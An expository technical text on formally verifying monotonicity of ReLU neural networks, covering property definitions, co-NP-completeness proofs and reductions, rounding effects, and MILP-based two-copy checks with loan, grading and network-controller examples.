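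So there is one definition, and the bank chooses which function to apply it to: the raw score, the softmax probability, a margin, or the decision itself. The equivalence has limited use for running a check. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot exactly reproduce the classifying network, whose output jumps between 0 and 1, unless that output is constant. A tool that accepts only ReLU networks and compares their outputs must therefore be given the decision in some other form.

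### Ranked classes

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes, ordered from lowest to highest. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) defines monotonicity for this case. If c(x) is the rank of the class that the model chooses for x, with the lowest class ranked lowest, the model is monotone when c(a) ≤ c(b) for every a and b such that b is at least as high as a in every input. With the more general input order from Wurm's papers, the requirement is that c(x) ≤ c(y) whenever Ax ≤ Ay. This property, ordered-class monotonicity, lets the chosen class change as long as it never drops in rank.

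Sharma and Wehrheim use it for their loan example, where the classes run from "no" through "low" and "medium" to "high". Their decision tree has just four rules. Together they give these loans, with income in thousands of dollars:

| | Income below 30 | Income from 30 to below 50 | Income of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract length below 10 | no | high | high |
| Contract length of 10 or more | medium | medium | high |

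The loan never gets smaller across each row, so the tree is monotone in income. The tree is not monotone in contract length, because the loan drops from "high" to "medium" down the middle column. The counterexample pair that Sharma and Wehrheim report is in that column.

Argmax monotonicity would give different answers on the same tree. (A tree has no scores, but the definition needs only its choices.)

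| Property | As income rises | As contract length rises |
|---|---|---|
| "No" stays "no" | fails | fails |
| "Medium" stays "medium" | fails | holds |
| "High" stays "high" | holds | fails |
| The loan never drops in rank | holds | fails |

Only the row for "high" agrees with the last row. "Medium" fails when income rises because customers move up to a "high" loan, which is what the bank wants. It passes when the contract gets longer because nobody with a medium loan loses it, even though customers with high loans lose theirs.

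For the top class, ordered-class monotonicity always implies argmax monotonicity, because any move out of the top class is a demotion, which ordered-class monotonicity forbids. The converse holds only if there are two classes. With three or more, a network could keep every "high" customer at "high" after a raise and still move someone else from "medium" to "no". For any class below the top, argmax monotonicity forbids promotions, which ordered-class monotonicity allows.

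A bank can also turn the ranked property into several yes-or-no properties. Kotłowski and Słowiński (2009), in *Rule Learning with Monotonicity Constraints*, split a problem with K ranked classes into K − 1 decisions of the form "at least class k". The final class is 1 plus the number of yes decisions, so it cannot drop if a higher input never turns a yes into a no. Conversely, if the final class never drops, it cannot fall below k after reaching k, so no yes turns into a no. For the loans in the tree, the bank would have to protect "at least medium" and "at least high". As the contract gets longer, "at least medium" never turns from yes to no, but "at least high" does.

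### How networks produce ranked decisions

The simplest way to get a monotone ranked decision is to compute one monotone score and apply several cut-offs. Marques-Silva and colleagues give the example of a model that grades students. Each mark runs from 0 to 10, and the final score is the larger of the mark for an optional research project and a weighted average of the other marks (30% quiz, 60% exam, 10% homework). A score of at least 9 earns an A, 7 a B, 5 a C, 4 a D and 2 an E, and anything lower is an F. The score never falls when a mark rises, so the grade never falls either.

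Ranked monotonicity also extends the corner argument to decisions. If the lowest and highest corners of a box get the same class, then every point between them gets it too. Marques-Silva and colleagues use this to explain individual decisions. A student with 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and no project scores 9.5, which is an A. To find out which marks guarantee the A, their algorithm takes one mark at a time and runs the model with that mark at its lowest and highest values:

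- With the quiz at 0, the grade falls to C, so the quiz mark matters.
- With the exam at 0, it falls to E, so the exam mark matters.
- With the homework at 0 or 10, the grade is A both times, so the homework does not matter.
- With the homework and project both at 0, and then both at 10, the grade is still A, so neither matters.

The quiz and exam marks are therefore enough for an A, whatever the other two marks are. Without monotonicity, the two corners could get the same class while a point between them got a different one. The algorithm needs only two runs per input and no knowledge of the model's internals. A lender with a monotone model could use it to tell an applicant which facts were sufficient for the decision, and the explanation would be proven to hold for the model.

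Many networks instead compute a separate score for each ranked class and let argmax choose. Zangooei and colleagues study networks of this kind that have learned by trial and error to control computer systems. One of them, Pensieve, selects the quality of the next few seconds of a streamed video from six bitrates between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second. They state two requirements for it:

- If the measured network speed rises, the chosen bitrate must not fall.
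- If less video is waiting in the viewer's buffer, the chosen bitrate must not rise, because a large download could interrupt playback.

Another example is CMARS, which decides how many blocks of radio capacity to give a group of mobile users. It should not allocate fewer blocks when other groups need less, or when the group's own signal gets worse. When checked, a small version of CMARS met only the signal requirement.

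Total monotonicity would make no sense for most of these actions. The score for 1,200 kilobits per second should peak at some moderate connection speed and fall below the scores for higher bitrates as the speed increases. Whether the score itself rises or falls doesn't matter to the viewer. The position of the winning action in the list has to be monotone, and Zangooei and colleagues define the property on that position. This definition works only if the network's outputs are listed in order of bitrate. If they were listed in another order, the check would still run, but its result would be meaningless.

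### When argmax breaks a monotone ranking

Even perfect probabilities can lead argmax to violate ordered-class monotonicity. Kotłowski and Słowiński (2012), in *On Nonparametric Ordinal Classification with Monotonicity Constraints*, give an example with three ranked classes, where the second input is higher than the first:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | At least 2 | At least 3 | Most probable | Median |
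|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower input | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Higher input | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

The higher input is more likely than the lower one to belong to class 2 or above, and equally likely to belong to class 3. But all the probability lost by class 1 goes to class 2, which becomes more probable than class 3, so the most probable class drops from 3 to 2.

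These are the true probabilities in Kotłowski and Słowiński's example, so the violation comes from the decision rule, and neither more data nor better training would remove it. Argmax is the best rule when all mistakes are equally bad, but with ranked classes, choosing class 1 when the truth is 3 is usually worse than choosing class 2. Kotłowski and Słowiński prove that, for penalties that depend only on how many ranks the choice is off, the best decision is guaranteed to be monotone exactly when the penalty is convex, meaning that each further rank of error adds at least as much penalty as the one before. A penalty of 1 for every mistake is not convex with three or more classes, because the second rank of error adds nothing. With two classes there is no second rank, so the problem cannot arise.

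If the penalty is the number of ranks by which the choice is off, the best choice is the median class, which we can take to be the highest class k for which the probability of "at least k" is 0.5 or more. If none of the "at least" probabilities falls when the input increases, every class that meets this condition for the lower input also meets it for the higher one, so the median cannot drop. In the table, it is 2 for both inputs. Choosing the median instead of the argmax therefore makes the decisions monotone whenever these probabilities are, but the median is not always the most probable class.

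A designer who wants to keep argmax can put a condition on the margins instead. For every two neighbouring classes, the score of the higher class minus the score of the lower one must never fall when the input increases. Margins between classes further apart are sums of these, so they cannot fall either. If the network chooses class k for some input, k still scores above every lower class for any higher input, so the decision can move to a higher class but never to a lower one. The example violates the condition because class 3 scores above class 2 for the lower input and below it for the higher one.

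### Matching the property to the use

The right property depends on how the output is used. An insurer that multiplies a risk score by a base price needs the score itself to be monotonic, because any drop in the score changes what the customer pays. A dosing algorithm that compares predicted glucose levels also uses the numbers themselves, whereas a fixed malware filter uses only the decision. A lender that approves applicants by argmax and sets their interest rates from the probability of "approve" has to check both properties, because neither implies the other when there are three or more classes.

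| Use of the output | Property to require | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a price or a credit limit | Total monotonicity of the number used | Any drop changes the amount |
| Ranking applicants or comparing options | Total monotonicity of the number used | Any drop can reverse the order of two cases |
| Accepting or rejecting at a cut-off that may change | Total monotonicity of the score | It is equivalent to a monotone decision at every cut-off |
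| Accepting or rejecting at a fixed cut-off or by argmax | Argmax monotonicity for "accept" | Changes in the score matter only if they reverse the decision |
| Choosing among unranked classes, one of which must persist | Argmax monotonicity for that class | A rising score or probability does not guarantee that the class wins |
| Choosing a grade, a bitrate or another ranked action | Ordered-class monotonicity | Moving up is allowed and moving down is not |

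## How hard the check is, and how the two variants reduce to each other

For ReLU networks, checking total monotonicity and checking argmax monotonicity are equally hard in theory, because both are co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method is fast on every network.

### What co-NP-complete means

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how quickly the time needed to answer them grows with the size of the input, here the network. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of questions that polynomial-time methods can answer. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, meaning short evidence that a polynomial-time method can check. It is in co-NP if every "no" has one.

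Deciding whether a network is monotone is in co-NP because a "no" answer has a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. Wurm's 2025 paper uses a list of the ReLU units that are active (have a positive weighted sum) on each input of a counterexample pair. It doesn't use the pair itself because the inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Given the list, each unit computes either its weighted sum or zero, so all the scores are linear functions of the inputs. Looking for a violating pair then means solving a set of linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time.

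For example, suppose in the toy loan network h₁ is active in both runs and h₂ is active only in the second. With equal debts, the first score is a − d and the second is (a′ − d) − 2(a′ − 4), which simplifies to 8 − a′ − d. The score therefore falls exactly when a + a′ > 8, as it does for incomes of 4 and 5.

Finding the right list is the hard part. Two runs of the toy network have only 2⁴ = 16 possible lists, but two runs of a network with 100 units have 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. To prove monotonicity, a verifier has to rule out all of them, one by one or in groups. Some monotone networks have short proofs, but no known kind of short proof works for all of them, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

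"Complete" means that every question in co-NP can be translated into this one in polynomial time. A polynomial-time monotonicity checker could therefore be used to answer all of them quickly, and all the questions in NP too, since swapping "yes" and "no" turns one class into the other. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this way, including finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Whether all of them have fast methods or none does is the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

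### Two runs as one run of a larger network

A reduction translates one question into another, so that a tool for the second can also answer the first. Wurm reduces checking either variant of monotonicity to checking a linear rule on a larger network. A linear rule has the form "if the inputs satisfy A, the outputs satisfy B", where A and B are conditions made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

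The larger network takes x and y as inputs, runs a copy of N on each, and outputs the scores from both copies. The condition on the inputs is Ax ≤ Ay. For total monotonicity, the condition on the outputs is N(x)ᵢ ≤ N(y)ᵢ.

For argmax monotonicity, the outputs must satisfy "if class i ranks first on x, then it ranks first on y". To write this with linear inequalities:

- Class i ranks first on x if N(x)ⱼ ≤ N(x)ᵢ for every class j.
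- It does not rank first on x if N(x)ⱼ > N(x)ᵢ for some j.
- An "if … then" statement holds when its first part is false or its second part is true.

The condition on the outputs is therefore:

N(y)ⱼ ≤ N(y)ᵢ for every j, or N(x)ⱼ > N(x)ᵢ for some j.

The formula printed in Wurm's paper has N(y)ᵢ instead of N(x)ᵢ at the very end. This is evidently a misprint, but anyone who copied it into a verifier would get wrong answers in both directions. In these examples, the scores are for "approve" and "refer", and the property protects "approve":

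| Scores on x | Scores on y | Change in decision | Correct formula | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (1, 2) | approve to refer | violated | satisfied |
| (1, 2) | (3, 4) | none, refer both times | satisfied | violated |

The printed formula compares scores from different runs. Since j can equal i, it holds whenever N(x)ᵢ > N(y)ᵢ, so it misses every case where approval is lost and the score for "approve" falls.

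The correct formula counts a tied class as ranking first. If the lender's software breaks ties in a fixed order, some of the comparisons become strict, but they stay linear. The larger network is twice the size of the original, so the translation itself takes little computation.

### From a score to a decision

Wurm also reduces total monotonicity to argmax monotonicity. A score never falls if and only if the decision is monotone at every cut-off. The reduction therefore makes the cut-off an extra input to the network, so one check covers all cut-offs.

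Wurm calls the new input a, but in the toy loan network a is already income, so call it c. The new network passes c through unchanged and outputs it as the score of a rival class:

N′(a, d, c) = (f(a, d), c)

Layers of ReLU units can carry c without changing it, because c = max(0, c) − max(0, −c). Class 1 ranks first when the loan score is at least c. Take the applicant with a debt of 10,000 dollars whose score falls from 3 to 2 when her income rises from 40,000 to 50,000:

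| Cut-off c | Outputs at a = 4 | First class | Outputs at a = 5 | First class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| 2.5 | (3, 2.5) | 1 | (2, 2.5) | 2 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | 2 | (2, 4) | 2 |

At c = 2.5, the fall in the score changes the decision. The verifier does not need this value in advance, because it searches over c along with the other inputs. However, the domain of c must include every value the score can take. If it covered only values from 0 to 1, the verifier would miss this drop.

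The input order needs a new column for c and two new rows. If income may rise while debt stays the same, the matrix is:

| a | d | c | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | income cannot fall |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | debt cannot fall |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | debt cannot rise |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | cut-off cannot fall |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | cut-off cannot rise |

The last row is necessary because without it the bank could raise the cut-off between the two runs, and even a monotone score would fail the check. The row above it is unnecessary because lowering the cut-off can never change the prediction from class 1 to another class.

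### Turning a logical formula into a monotonicity check

Wurm's 2026 paper shows that the check is hard by starting from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. An instance is a formula made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", where each variable can be true or false. The problem is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Deciding whether a formula is *un*satisfiable is co-NP-complete.

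From any such formula, Wurm builds a ReLU network g that outputs zero on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable:

- Each variable p has an input z. The truth value of "p" is 2(z − ½), and that of "not p" is 2(½ − z), with both cut off below 0 and above 1. Two ReLU units are enough for each, since 2·max(0, z − ½) − 2·max(0, z − 1) gives the first.
- Each clause adds up the truth values of its parts and cuts off the sum at 1.
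- If there are m clauses, g adds up their values, subtracts m − 1, and replaces a negative result with zero.

Two clauses with two parts each are enough to see how this works. Take "p or q" and "not p or not q", which are both true when exactly one of p and q is true:

| Input for p | Input for q | "p or q" | "not p or not q" | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
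| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the formula has a satisfying assignment, setting each input to 0 or 1 to match that assignment gives every clause the value 1, so g = m − (m − 1) = 1.

If no assignment satisfies every clause, g is zero even for inputs between 0 and 1. Rounding each input to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise gives an assignment, so at least one clause is false after rounding. Each part of that clause also has truth value 0 at the original inputs. For example, if "p" is false after rounding, then z ≤ ½, so 2(z − ½) is not positive. The clause therefore contributes 0 and the others contribute at most 1 each, so the total is at most m − 1.

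The last step adds an input t between 0 and 1 and a single output:

M(z, t) = max(0, g(z) − t)

If g is zero everywhere, M is too, so its output never falls as t rises. If g(z) is positive for some z, then M falls from g(z) at t = 0 to zero at t = g(z), and these two inputs form a counterexample pair. In the third row of the table, the output falls from 0.4 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 0.4.

So M is monotone in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and a fast monotonicity checker would solve 3-SAT quickly. The equivalence also depends on the domain, because for negative t the output would fall as t rises even if g were zero.

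The construction takes very little time. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 1,203 units. Argmax monotonicity is at least as hard to check as total monotonicity, because the cut-off reduction reduces checking total monotonicity to checking argmax monotonicity.

Monotonicity is hard to check even for networks with one hidden layer and a ReLU output unit. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether a network f with one hidden layer and one output stays at or below a given limit s on a region. This problem reduces to checking monotonicity, because f stays within the limit exactly when, for every x in the region, max(0, f(x) − s − t) never decreases as t increases from 0.

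### From a decision back to a score

Wurm's last step can also turn an argmax question into a question about a score. With two classes, let m(x) be the margin of "approve" over "refer". A raise from x to y costs the applicant her approval when m(x) is positive and m(y) is negative, so the smaller of m(x) and −m(y) is positive exactly when this happens. Call it w(x, y), and consider:

max(0, w(x, y) − t)

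The inputs are now x, y and t. The domain includes only pairs with Ax ≤ Ay and t ≥ 0, and only t can increase in the input order. Apart from ties, this score is monotone in t exactly when moving from x to y never turns an approval into a rejection.

The earlier network P computes the scores (x, 2x − 1), so its margin is 1 − x. For a raise from 0.75 to 1.5, m(x) is 0.25 and −m(y) is 0.5, so w is 0.25. The new score falls from 0.25 at t = 0 to zero at t = 0.25. ReLU units can compute the minimum of two numbers, so the result is still a ReLU network. With more than two classes, the same formula works if m is the smallest margin of "approve" over any other class.

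### How slow the worst case is

Until October 2026, researchers widely assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI proved it false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's exponent is proportional to n·log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n.

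The result has no practical consequences for monotonicity checks. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A network check would probably have the same problem, since the formula would have to represent all the network's arithmetic. Even for 3-SAT, algorithms of this kind gain nothing below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new method will never beat the one today's practical solvers use.

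Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible. It says that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps for any c below 1. Wurm's construction produces a network whose size is proportional to the formula's. So if this hypothesis is true, no complete monotonicity checker can handle every network with N units in about 2^(N^c) steps for any c below 1 either, and the worst case remains close to exponential.

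### Other properties of the same difficulty

The network g shows that two other checks are hard. One is interval verification, which means checking whether a network's outputs stay within given limits for all inputs in a region. Since g either is zero everywhere or reaches 1 somewhere, checking whether it stays below ½ determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

For counterfactual fairness, Wurm uses two classes, one with a constant score of 1 and the other with the score 2 − 2·max(0, g(z) + t − 1). Switching the protected attribute replaces t with 1 − t. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the second score is always 2, so the switch never changes the decision. If it is satisfiable, g(z) = 1 for some z. For that z, the second score is 2 at t = 0 and 0 at t = 1, so the switch changes the decision.

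Checking any of the three properties is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, although the properties mean different things. For example, a loan network could keep every score between 0 and 10 but still penalise higher incomes and favour men.

They are in co-NP because each has the form "for all inputs, this linear condition holds", where the inputs may include those of a second run. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether *some* trigger pattern forces one class for *all* values of the other inputs. Wurm proves that this problem is one level harder in the polynomial hierarchy when the trigger's values come from a finite list, so a polynomial number of calls to a monotonicity or robustness verifier could not decide it unless two levels of the hierarchy coincide.

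Wurm concludes that the solvers used to certify robustness can also verify monotonicity with the same computational effort. The two problems are in the same complexity class, but their running times on a particular network can differ. A global monotonicity check uses two copies of the network and usually covers a much larger region than a local robustness check, so many more units can be either active or inactive.

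Networks with sigmoid units, which compute 1/(1 + e^(−z)), are at least as hard to check. Checking their monotonicity is hard for the universal theory of the reals, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities holds for all real values of its variables. This class contains co-NP, and nobody knows whether it is larger. In Wurm's view, this explains why monotonicity checkers either accept only piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks, or are incomplete.

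### Monotonicity rules never conflict

Wurm's 2025 paper calls a set of rules consistent if some network obeys all of them. Deciding consistency is co-NP-hard for rules that limit the outputs on given regions of inputs. It is easy for monotonicity rules, which are always consistent because a network that gives every input the same scores obeys all of them.

A consistency check therefore cannot catch mistakes in a list of monotonicity requirements. Suppose a bank requires that the score never fall as income rises, and a second team mistakenly adds that it must never rise with income. The two rules are consistent, but together they force the network to ignore income, so the bank would get a less useful model and no error message.

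Wurm calls a set of rules exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for each input. No set of monotonicity rules is exhaustive, because a network that always outputs 1 and a network that always outputs 2 both obey every such rule. Wurm leaves open whether adding rules of other kinds could determine what a non-constant network computes.

A bank must therefore judge accuracy separately, and high accuracy may not be enough. For example, a model that predicts every law student will pass the bar exam is monotone and, on Wang and Gupta's data, nearly as accurate as the trained models. But it is useless for deciding which students need help. The bank should also check how much the score changes with income.

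### Why particular networks can still be easy

The hardness proof shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is correct on *every* ReLU network, but a particular network may still be easy to check. For example, if all the weights are non-negative, the network is monotone in all inputs, so checking the signs of the weights is enough. Fortnow likewise says that, even if P ≠ NP, solvers for logical formulas may work well on the problems people care about.

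The difficulty of the check depends heavily on the number of inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, each unit switches between active and inactive along a line. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so almost none of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible activation patterns occur. With 20 inputs, the limit rises to about 7 × 10²⁰ regions. This is one reason the wildfire researchers could decide all their monotonicity queries after reducing 1,250 inputs to one.

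*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a verifier that visits every one of these regions in the domain and checks whether the network's linear function there rises or falls with the chosen input. This also locates any violations. The same traversal checked three other properties on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs each.

*Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that it is co-NP-complete to check whether a network outputs zero at one point and a positive number everywhere else in a region. Engineers use this property to prove that a control system is stable. The check is hard in general, but the paper also gives a method that certifies particular networks exactly. Most of the work is finding the regions and their corners.

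There is also evidence that hard cases are not rare. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian on ReLU networks with a little random noise added to every weight and bias. No sound and complete verifier for these networks runs in polynomial time on average, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. However, the noise is added to the worst possible starting network, whereas real networks are trained on data, so how long a verifier takes on real networks has to be measured by experiment.

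If a verifier runs out of time, the bank doesn't learn whether its network is monotone. The bank can give the verifier more time or a smaller domain, or train a network that is easier to check.

### What rounding changes

These results assume exact arithmetic, but rounding can make even a rising function fall. Take

f(x) = max(0, 1.5x) − max(0, 1.4x),

which equals 0.1x for positive x, and suppose that the computer rounds each of the two terms to a whole number:

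| x | Exact terms | Exact score | Rounded terms | Computed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 and 1.4 | 0.1 | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.0 and 2.8 | 0.2 | 3 and 3 | 0 |

The computed score falls even though the exact score rises. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds far less coarsely, so it causes much smaller drops, but compressed networks that store values as small whole numbers are closer to this example. Rounding can also hide a violation. If the exact score falls from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, both values round to 0 and the drop disappears.

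Networks with only non-negative weights do not have this problem. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and neither does adding the same number to both, multiplying both by a non-negative weight, or applying ReLU. The computed score therefore cannot fall when an input increases, provided the computer performs the operations in the same order both times. The function f has this problem because it subtracts one rounded number from another.

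Finite precision also changes the complexity of verification. Wurm cites Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, who showed that verifying networks in finite-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains co-NP and is probably larger.

A plain monotonicity requirement only compares numbers. If the computer stores each input in, say, 32 bits, a violating pair is a short certificate, because anyone can run the program on both members of the pair and compare the results. The check therefore stays in co-NP. The number of input combinations to try is finite, but ten 32-bit inputs have 2³²⁰ of them.

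## Checking the property by comparing two copies of the network

The most direct way to check a monotonicity property is to give a solver two copies of the network and have it search for a counterexample pair. The procedure has four steps:

1. Duplicate the network. Both copies have the same weights, but each has its own input, x or x′.
2. Tie the inputs together by requiring Ax ≤ Ax′, and require both to lie in the domain.
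3. Negate the property. If the score f must not fall, the negation is f(x) > f(x′).
4. Ask the solver for an x and an x′ that meet all these conditions at once.

If the solver finds such inputs, they are a counterexample pair. If it proves that none exist, the network has the property.

The third step, negating the property, is easy to forget. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that users have to do it by hand because VNN-LIB can only express queries about whether a satisfying input exists. Someone who forgets will search for a pair with f(x) ≤ f(x′), which any input paired with itself satisfies. For every network, the solver then returns "satisfiable", which normally means it found a violation. Running the network on the returned pair exposes the mistake, because the output does not fall.

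### A network small enough to check by hand

Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x between 0 and 1. The first unit always outputs x, because x is never negative. The second unit is off (outputs zero) up to x = 0.5 and on after that. Two copies therefore give four cases:

| Second unit on x | Second unit on x′ | f(x) − f(x′) | Largest drop if x ≤ x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x − x′ | 0 |
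| off | on | x + x′ − 1 | 0.5 |
| on | off | 1 − x − x′ | 0 |
| on | on | x′ − x | 0.5 |

The largest drop occurs at x = 0.5 and x′ = 1, where the outputs are 0.5 and 0. If the domain ended at 0.5, only the first row would apply, and the table would prove that f is monotone.

### How a solver handles the cases

A solver can't write out every case for a larger network, so it turns the choice between on and off into a variable. In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), all constraints are linear, but some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU unit has weighted sum z and output v, and z always lies between −M and M. Let a be a variable that must be 0 or 1. These constraints then force v to equal max(0, z):

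- v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z
- v ≤ M·a
- v ≤ z + M·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes v ≤ z, so v = z. If a = 0, the middle one becomes v ≤ 0, so v = 0. In the example above, the second unit has z = 2x − 1, so M can be 1. At x = 0.75, z is 0.5, so a cannot be 0, because v would have to be both at most 0 and at least 0.5.

Vidot (2022) uses this encoding in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*. Zangooei and colleagues avoid M by writing z = v − s, where v and s are nonnegative, and using the 0-or-1 variable to force one of them to be zero.

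The solver starts by letting every such variable take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and quick to solve. Every solution to the original problem is still allowed in this relaxed version, so the largest drop in the relaxed problem is an upper limit on the largest drop in the original. If the limit is zero, the solver has proved the property. Otherwise it picks a variable, solves the problem once with the variable at 0 and once with it at 1, and continues in the same way. This method is called branch and bound.

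The value of M affects how much branching the solver has to do. With M = 1, the relaxed problem in the example gives a limit of 0.5, which is already the true answer. With M = 10, which is also valid, the limit is 5. Vidot suggests using fast, incomplete verifiers to find tighter values of M for each unit before the main search.

MILP solvers do not accept strict inequalities such as f(x) > f(x′). Vidot uses f(x) ≥ f(x′) + ε instead, where ε is a small positive number, so that equal outputs do not count as a violation. A proof then does not rule out drops smaller than ε. The alternative is to have the solver find the largest drop, as Kushner and colleagues did for their glucose networks. This also measures the worst violation, but the solver has to keep searching after it finds a first counterexample.

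### Changing the query for a different property

The two copies and the input order stay the same whichever output property the engineer chooses. Only the negated condition changes:

| Property | What the solver must find |
|---|---|
| Total monotonicity for class i | the score of class i is lower on x′ than on x |
| Argmax monotonicity for class i | class i ranks first on x, and some other class scores higher on x′ |
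| Ordered-class monotonicity | the class chosen for x′ has a lower rank than the class chosen for x |

For argmax monotonicity, the engineer can run one query for each rival class j. Each query requires N(x)ᵢ ≥ N(x)ₖ for every class k, and N(x′)ⱼ > N(x′)ᵢ. A lender with the classes "approve", "refer" and "refuse" needs two queries to verify the property for "approve". The property holds if neither query has a solution.

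For ordered-class monotonicity, the query has to compare the positions of the winning classes. Zangooei and colleagues compute the position t with more whole-number variables. Suppose the scores s₁, …, sₙ all lie between −M and M. They add a number m and a 0-or-1 variable qⱼ for each class, and require:

- m ≥ sⱼ for every j
- m ≤ sⱼ + 2M·(1 − qⱼ) for every j
- q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ = 1
- t = 1·q₁ + 2·q₂ + … + n·qₙ

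Exactly one qⱼ equals 1. For that class, the second constraint becomes m ≤ sⱼ, and since m is at least every score, sⱼ must be the highest. For the other classes, the extra 2M makes the second constraint always true. With scores of 2, 5 and 3, for example, the solver must set q₂ = 1, so t = 2. Setting q₃ = 1 would require m to be both at least 5 and at most 3, which is impossible.

The same constraints give the position t′ for the second copy, and the negated property is t ≥ t′ + 1. This needs no ε, because positions are whole numbers.

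An engineer can also run this check without the selector variables. The choice drops in rank exactly when some class k ranks first on x and some lower class l ranks first on x′, and both conditions are linear. With 30 classes, there are 435 such pairs, so the engineer could run 435 simpler queries instead of one.

### When one copy is enough

If the engineer fixes one input of the pair, such as a real applicant x₀, the solver needs only one copy of the network. Running the network once gives the constant f(x₀). The solver then looks for an x′ with Ax₀ ≤ Ax′ and f(x′) < f(x₀), which is an ordinary check of whether the output can fall below a fixed limit.

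A single-copy query has half as many ReLU units as a two-copy query and usually a much smaller region to search. If only income may rise, the solver searches only along a line. The wildfire researchers checked their detector this way, comparing each stronger fire with the fire at its original intensity.

The proof covers only pairs that contain x₀. In the example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), f(0) = 0 and the output is never negative, so the check at x₀ = 0 succeeds. The check at x₀ = 1 also succeeds, because no higher input exists. Yet the output falls from 0.5 to 0 as x rises from 0.5 to 1. A check at x₀ = 0.25 would have found the problem, since f(0.25) = 0.25 and f(0.9) = 0.1.

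Checking many fixed inputs makes the engineer more likely to find a violation. A single-copy check can also be useful on its own, for example to determine whether a particular applicant could have scored lower with a higher income. But for a global guarantee, both inputs have to vary, unless the engineer can replace the comparison with a condition on the network's derivatives.

### A controller with 30 ranked actions

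Zangooei and colleagues tested the two-copy method on CMARS, the radio-capacity controller. Their network had 19 inputs scaled between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units, and 30 possible actions. Two copies therefore need 64 on-or-off variables for the ReLU units and 60 for the choice of action.

They gave the first copy an input T and the second copy T + S, and used S to say which inputs could move. They checked two monotonicity properties:

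| Property | Inputs that may fall | Required of the allocation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel compensation | signal quality | must not fall | held |
| Multiplexing gain | three measures of other groups' demand | must not fall | failed |

According to Zangooei and colleagues, the counterexample to the second property pointed to an unusual but important situation that was missing from the training data. They also checked robustness and found that changing the inputs by at most 0.0001 could change the allocation by 16 blocks. Two distant actions probably had almost the same score, so a tiny change was enough to switch between them. Such a switch can also violate ordered-class monotonicity, even if every score changes smoothly.

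In tests with 15 actions and networks of different sizes, a query took 0.87 seconds on a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. With wider layers, run times became impractically long, reaching hours, as the worst-case theory would suggest.

Zangooei and colleagues used Gurobi, a general-purpose MILP solver, because they could not enter their whole-number variables in the specialised neural network verifiers Marabou and CROWN. Those verifiers use the layered structure of a network to bound its outputs quickly, so the run times with Gurobi are weak evidence of what a specialised tool could do. The 435 simpler queries would avoid the selector variables, but they did not try this.

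### The Airbus braking-distance estimator

In a thesis, Vidot examines how much of the input space violates monotonicity. The method first appeared in *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (2022), and Ducoffe and colleagues later published a journal version.

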